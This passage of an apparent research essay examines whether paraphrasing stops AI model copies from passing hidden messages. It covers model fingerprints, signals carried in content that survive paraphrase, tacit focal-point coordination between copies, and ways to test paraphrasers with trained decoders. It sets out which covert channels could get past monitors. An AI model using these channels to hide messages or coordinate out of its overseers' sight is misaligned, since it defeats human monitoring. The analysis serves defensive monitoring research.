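Scarlett and Cevher first introduce a simpler version of the inequality, which would give only 1.44 bits for the top row and a useless negative number for the two Llama models.

These are lower limits, and a better method can raise them. When Modarres and colleagues compared each answer with the average answer to the same prompt, accuracy on the paraphrased and normalised texts rose to 59.4%, which implies at least 0.88 bits. The smallest figure comes from about 1,600 answers, so allowing for chance, it could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.015.

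All these bits measure information about who wrote the text, not how long a message it could carry. The 0.77 bits looks similar to the rate that Roger and Greenblatt measured for most hiding schemes after paraphrase, but it would be a message rate only if the sender could choose which of the eight models wrote each text. A running copy can't do that because it can't swap its weights for another model's.

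### From a trace to a chosen message

A fingerprint is mostly outside the writer's control. GPT-4o mini's text was just as easy to recognise as machine-written when the model was told to copy a person's style, and assistants told to preserve an author's voice still changed it in their usual direction. If a habit survives because a model can't avoid producing it, the model can't vary it to send a message.

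Fingerprints rest on the same kinds of features that a model can be trained to vary deliberately to carry a message. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, models learned to signal an applicant's group through formatting, wording, sentence structure or content, and read the signal back without error. But a model may not be able to control the particular habits that survive paraphrase, and none of the attribution studies tests whether it can.

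A copy that receives a message also lacks the labelled answers that a classifier learns from. In the eight-model test, each classifier had about 5,100. The copy would need to have learned a scheme in advance or be able to guess one.

A model that has learned to write a signal can't necessarily read it. Anwar and colleagues studied a model whose loan summaries varied with the applicant's nationality. When they asked the same model to infer the nationality, it did no better with the summary than without it.

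*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested whether an isolated copy could read a signal by guessing, without training or an agreed scheme. Most of the seven models tested did poorly once the signal had to be inconspicuous, although one did well. Coordination was weaker between different models than between copies of the same one. *More than Independent* (2026) cites earlier work in which copies agreed less often when they had to settle on one exact hiding scheme than on easier targets.

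Neither result involves a paraphraser, which would make the recipient's task harder. A single paraphrase can badly mislead a classifier trained only on unaltered text, and a recipient that expects the original wording is in a similar position.

### When a few bits are enough

A very short message can still matter. If two copies already have the same plan, one bit could tell the second whether to begin.

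However, the recipient has to read that bit reliably. If the only available feature were as weak as the trace that distinguishes the two Llama models after paraphrase and normalisation, the sender would have to repeat the same yes or no in about 600 independent texts for the recipient to be right 99% of the time. This might be possible for copies that exchange thousands of messages, but not for copies that exchange only a handful.

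A signal in the choice of content is a more serious problem, because a faithful paraphrase has to keep the content. In the loan experiment, one such signal survived aggressive paraphrase completely, even though 83% of the word pairs in the rewritten summaries were new.

This is a better reason to doubt the paraphrase defence than the survival of fingerprints is. Even if a paraphraser made every model's wording identical, a recipient could still learn something from which facts the sender included.

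### Copies that no classifier can tell apart

Two instances could also share a hiding scheme even if no one can tell them apart by their writing. This is possible for identical instances with the same settings and input, which might have learned the scheme in training, before anyone made the copies, or received it in their instructions.

Attribution compares the texts of one copy with those of another. Reading a message means comparing what a single copy writes when it has different things to say. Suppose that each copy's texts follow the probabilities P₀ when its hidden message is "no" and P₁ when it is "yes", and that each message is equally common. Over many texts, both copies then follow

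½P₀ + ½P₁

The distance D between the two copies is zero, so no classifier can beat chance at telling them apart. The distance between P₀ and P₁ can still be anything up to 1, and when it is 1, a recipient who knows the scheme can read every message correctly.

Failing to tell two copies apart is therefore no evidence that they aren't communicating. If anything, being identical helps them communicate, because any scheme one copy has learned is available to the other.

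### Agreement without any message

Copies can also coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't talk to each other often settle on an option that stands out, called a focal point. For example, people trying to meet in Paris might choose the Eiffel Tower.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people and 16 language models. Each participant answered open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, without seeing anyone else's answer. Some earned a reward for any valid answer, some for matching a partner's answer and some for differing from it.

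| Reward | Two copies of one model gave the same answer | Two people gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| For matching | 72% | 31% |
| For differing | 27% | 4% |

If a model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, two independent copies agree with probability Σ *p*ᵢ². A model that gives its favourite answer 85% of the time will agree with its copy about 72% of the time. The same concentration on one answer makes it harder for the copies to differ when they have to, because nothing determines which one should change its answer. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that in other games, two copies tended to make the same choice when they needed to take different actions.

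The models matched more often when matching was rewarded and less often when it was penalised, so matching was not entirely automatic. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed the model's written reasoning but had little effect on the results. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern as copies, but differed less from people than copies did. Agreement fell when Ballestero and colleagues gave the models different personas or raised the temperature.

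In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models similar problems with a short list of options. Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't help; the larger GPT-OSS model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option listed.

In one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match usually chose Florida, while models tended to choose the first option. When the instructions recommended the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. Copies that pick the first option will agree if they see the list in the same order, so shuffling it separately for each copy would remove that source of agreement, though it would not remove a preference for Ontario.

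Copies may also imitate behaviour that everyone can see. In *More than Independent*, 64 copies of one model shared a wiki, and a copy was more likely to post a note after reading a page that already had more notes.

Two instances can make the same unusual choice without exchanging a hidden message, so it helps to compare their agreement with how often isolated copies agree when given the same inputs. If isolated copies match 72% of the time, then 72% agreement between connected copies is no evidence of communication.

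Copies can't use this kind of agreement to share a fact that only one of them has seen. But paraphrasing their messages doesn't prevent the agreement, which also makes short messages more useful. If the copies would choose the same plan anyway, the sender needs to convey only whether to carry it out.

### What this means for the paraphrase defence

A developer could use a paraphraser from another lineage, which would replace the sender's habitual phrases with different ones and would be less likely to reproduce a phrase that both the sender and recipient tend to use. It might also miss signals that a related model would detect, as the experiment with GPT-4.1 readers suggests. A developer could have a related model inspect each message and an unrelated one rewrite it, but nobody has published a test of this arrangement. The loan experiment can't show what a different lineage would add, because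 its paraphraser was the same base model that the researchers had trained to send and read the signals. If a signal is in content that a faithful paraphrase has to preserve, a paraphraser from any lineage would leave it in place.

Summaries discard more of the sender's choices than paraphrases do. By Fano's inequality, the five assistants' answers in the study by Sun and colleagues contained at least 2.1 bits of information about their source before rewriting, at least 1.7 after paraphrase and at least 0.5 after summary. These figures suggest how much of a writer's individual style each treatment removes, though they don't measure how large a message the text could carry. A summary can also weaken a signal in the content, because the summariser decides which facts to keep, but it may leave out details the recipient needs for its work.

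Unlike paraphrasing free text, using a fixed format guarantees a limit on how much information a message can carry, because it limits the number of possible messages. A form with four fields and ten permitted values for each allows 10,000 different messages, so it can carry at most about 13.3 bits, hidden or open. Tighter constraints also weaken fingerprints. In the tasks that Modarres and colleagues designed, identification accuracy on explanation, advice and creative writing implies at least 1.9 to 2.6 bits of information about which model wrote the text. For rewriting and combining sources, the minimum is only about 0.3 bits.

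An AI system that reports in a fixed format can't report anything the format doesn't cover, including unexpected problems its developers would want to know about. Adding a free-text field solves this but removes the limit on hidden information.

More aggressive rewriting can also damage the content. Among the summaries whose signal lay in word choice, Anwar and colleagues' stronger paraphraser damaged relevant content in 24% of those checked. In one case, it changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half". An error like that could matter more to a team of AI agents than the hidden message the paraphraser was supposed to remove.

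### Testing with a trained decoder

To test whether a paraphraser works, a developer can hide known messages in a set of texts, paraphrase them, and train a decoder on some of the paraphrases, each labelled with its hidden message. The decoder's accuracy on the remaining paraphrases shows how much of the hidden information is still readable. This is a better test than asking another model whether the paraphrases look suspicious, which can't establish that the paraphraser works.

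Because the labels are now messages rather than authors, Fano's inequality can give the developer a lower bound on how much of the hidden message survives. If the two groups of applicants in the loan experiment were equally common, each summary carried one hidden bit. After aggressive paraphrase, one content signal kept at least 0.7 bits and the other kept the whole bit. One formatting signal kept at least 0.17 bits.

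The word-choice signal still carried at least 0.04 bits of information, even though the decoder was wrong more than half the time. A decoder trained on paraphrased summaries might recover more.

The steganographic gap is the recipient's advantage over a reader who doesn't know the scheme. It helps to separate a lost signal from damage to the rest of the text, because damage should affect both readers. For one formatting signal, the gap was 52 percentage points on the original summaries, 51 after the milder paraphrase and 13 after the aggressive one. For word choice, it fell from 28 points to 12 and then to −32. A negative gap means that the altered signal misled the recipient, so it doesn't prove that nothing survived.

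The test also has to be large enough. 100 texts are too few to distinguish a decoder that is right 54.7% of the time from one that guesses, and reliably detecting a leak that small takes more than 1,000. Even a large test covers only the signals the developer thought to plant, and a sender that has adapted to the paraphraser might get more information past it.

### Where telling relatives apart is useful

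The value of attribution depends on what a monitor already knows and how much text it can collect.

| Monitoring task | What the monitor needs to find out | Value of telling close relatives apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an incident | Which model wrote a particular text | High, but one text is often weak evidence |
| Detecting a swapped model | Whether a service still runs the model it advertises | High, because the monitor can request many answers |
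| Catching hidden messages | Whether a text tells its recipient something it doesn't tell the monitor | Low, because the monitor usually knows the sender |

An investigator tracing an incident may have only one text, and then it matters how widely each candidate is used. Suppose that a service sends nine tenths of its requests to Llama 3.1 8B and the rest to the 70B version, and that a classifier is 62.1% accurate on both. If it attributes a harmful answer to the 70B model, the probability that this is correct is

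0.1 × 0.621 / (0.1 × 0.621 + 0.9 × 0.379) = 0.15

The smaller model is still much more likely to be the source. A record of which model handled the request would be far better evidence, so attribution is most useful when no such record exists or someone may have altered it.

Detecting a swap is easier because the monitor can choose the prompts and repeat the test. Results from Modarres and colleagues suggest that asking for advice or a story works better than asking for a rewritten passage. A monitor should also test the behaviour that matters most, such as the refusals missing from the altered DeepSeek copy.

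In a team of AI agents, the developer normally has a log of which instance sent each message, so there is no need to identify the sender from the writing. To look for hidden messages, a monitor can keep the model and its visible task the same, change only the private information an instance has, and check whether a decoder can recover that information from the text. Comparing fingerprints can't replace this test, because two instances with identical fingerprints could still reveal private information in their text, and two with very different fingerprints might not.
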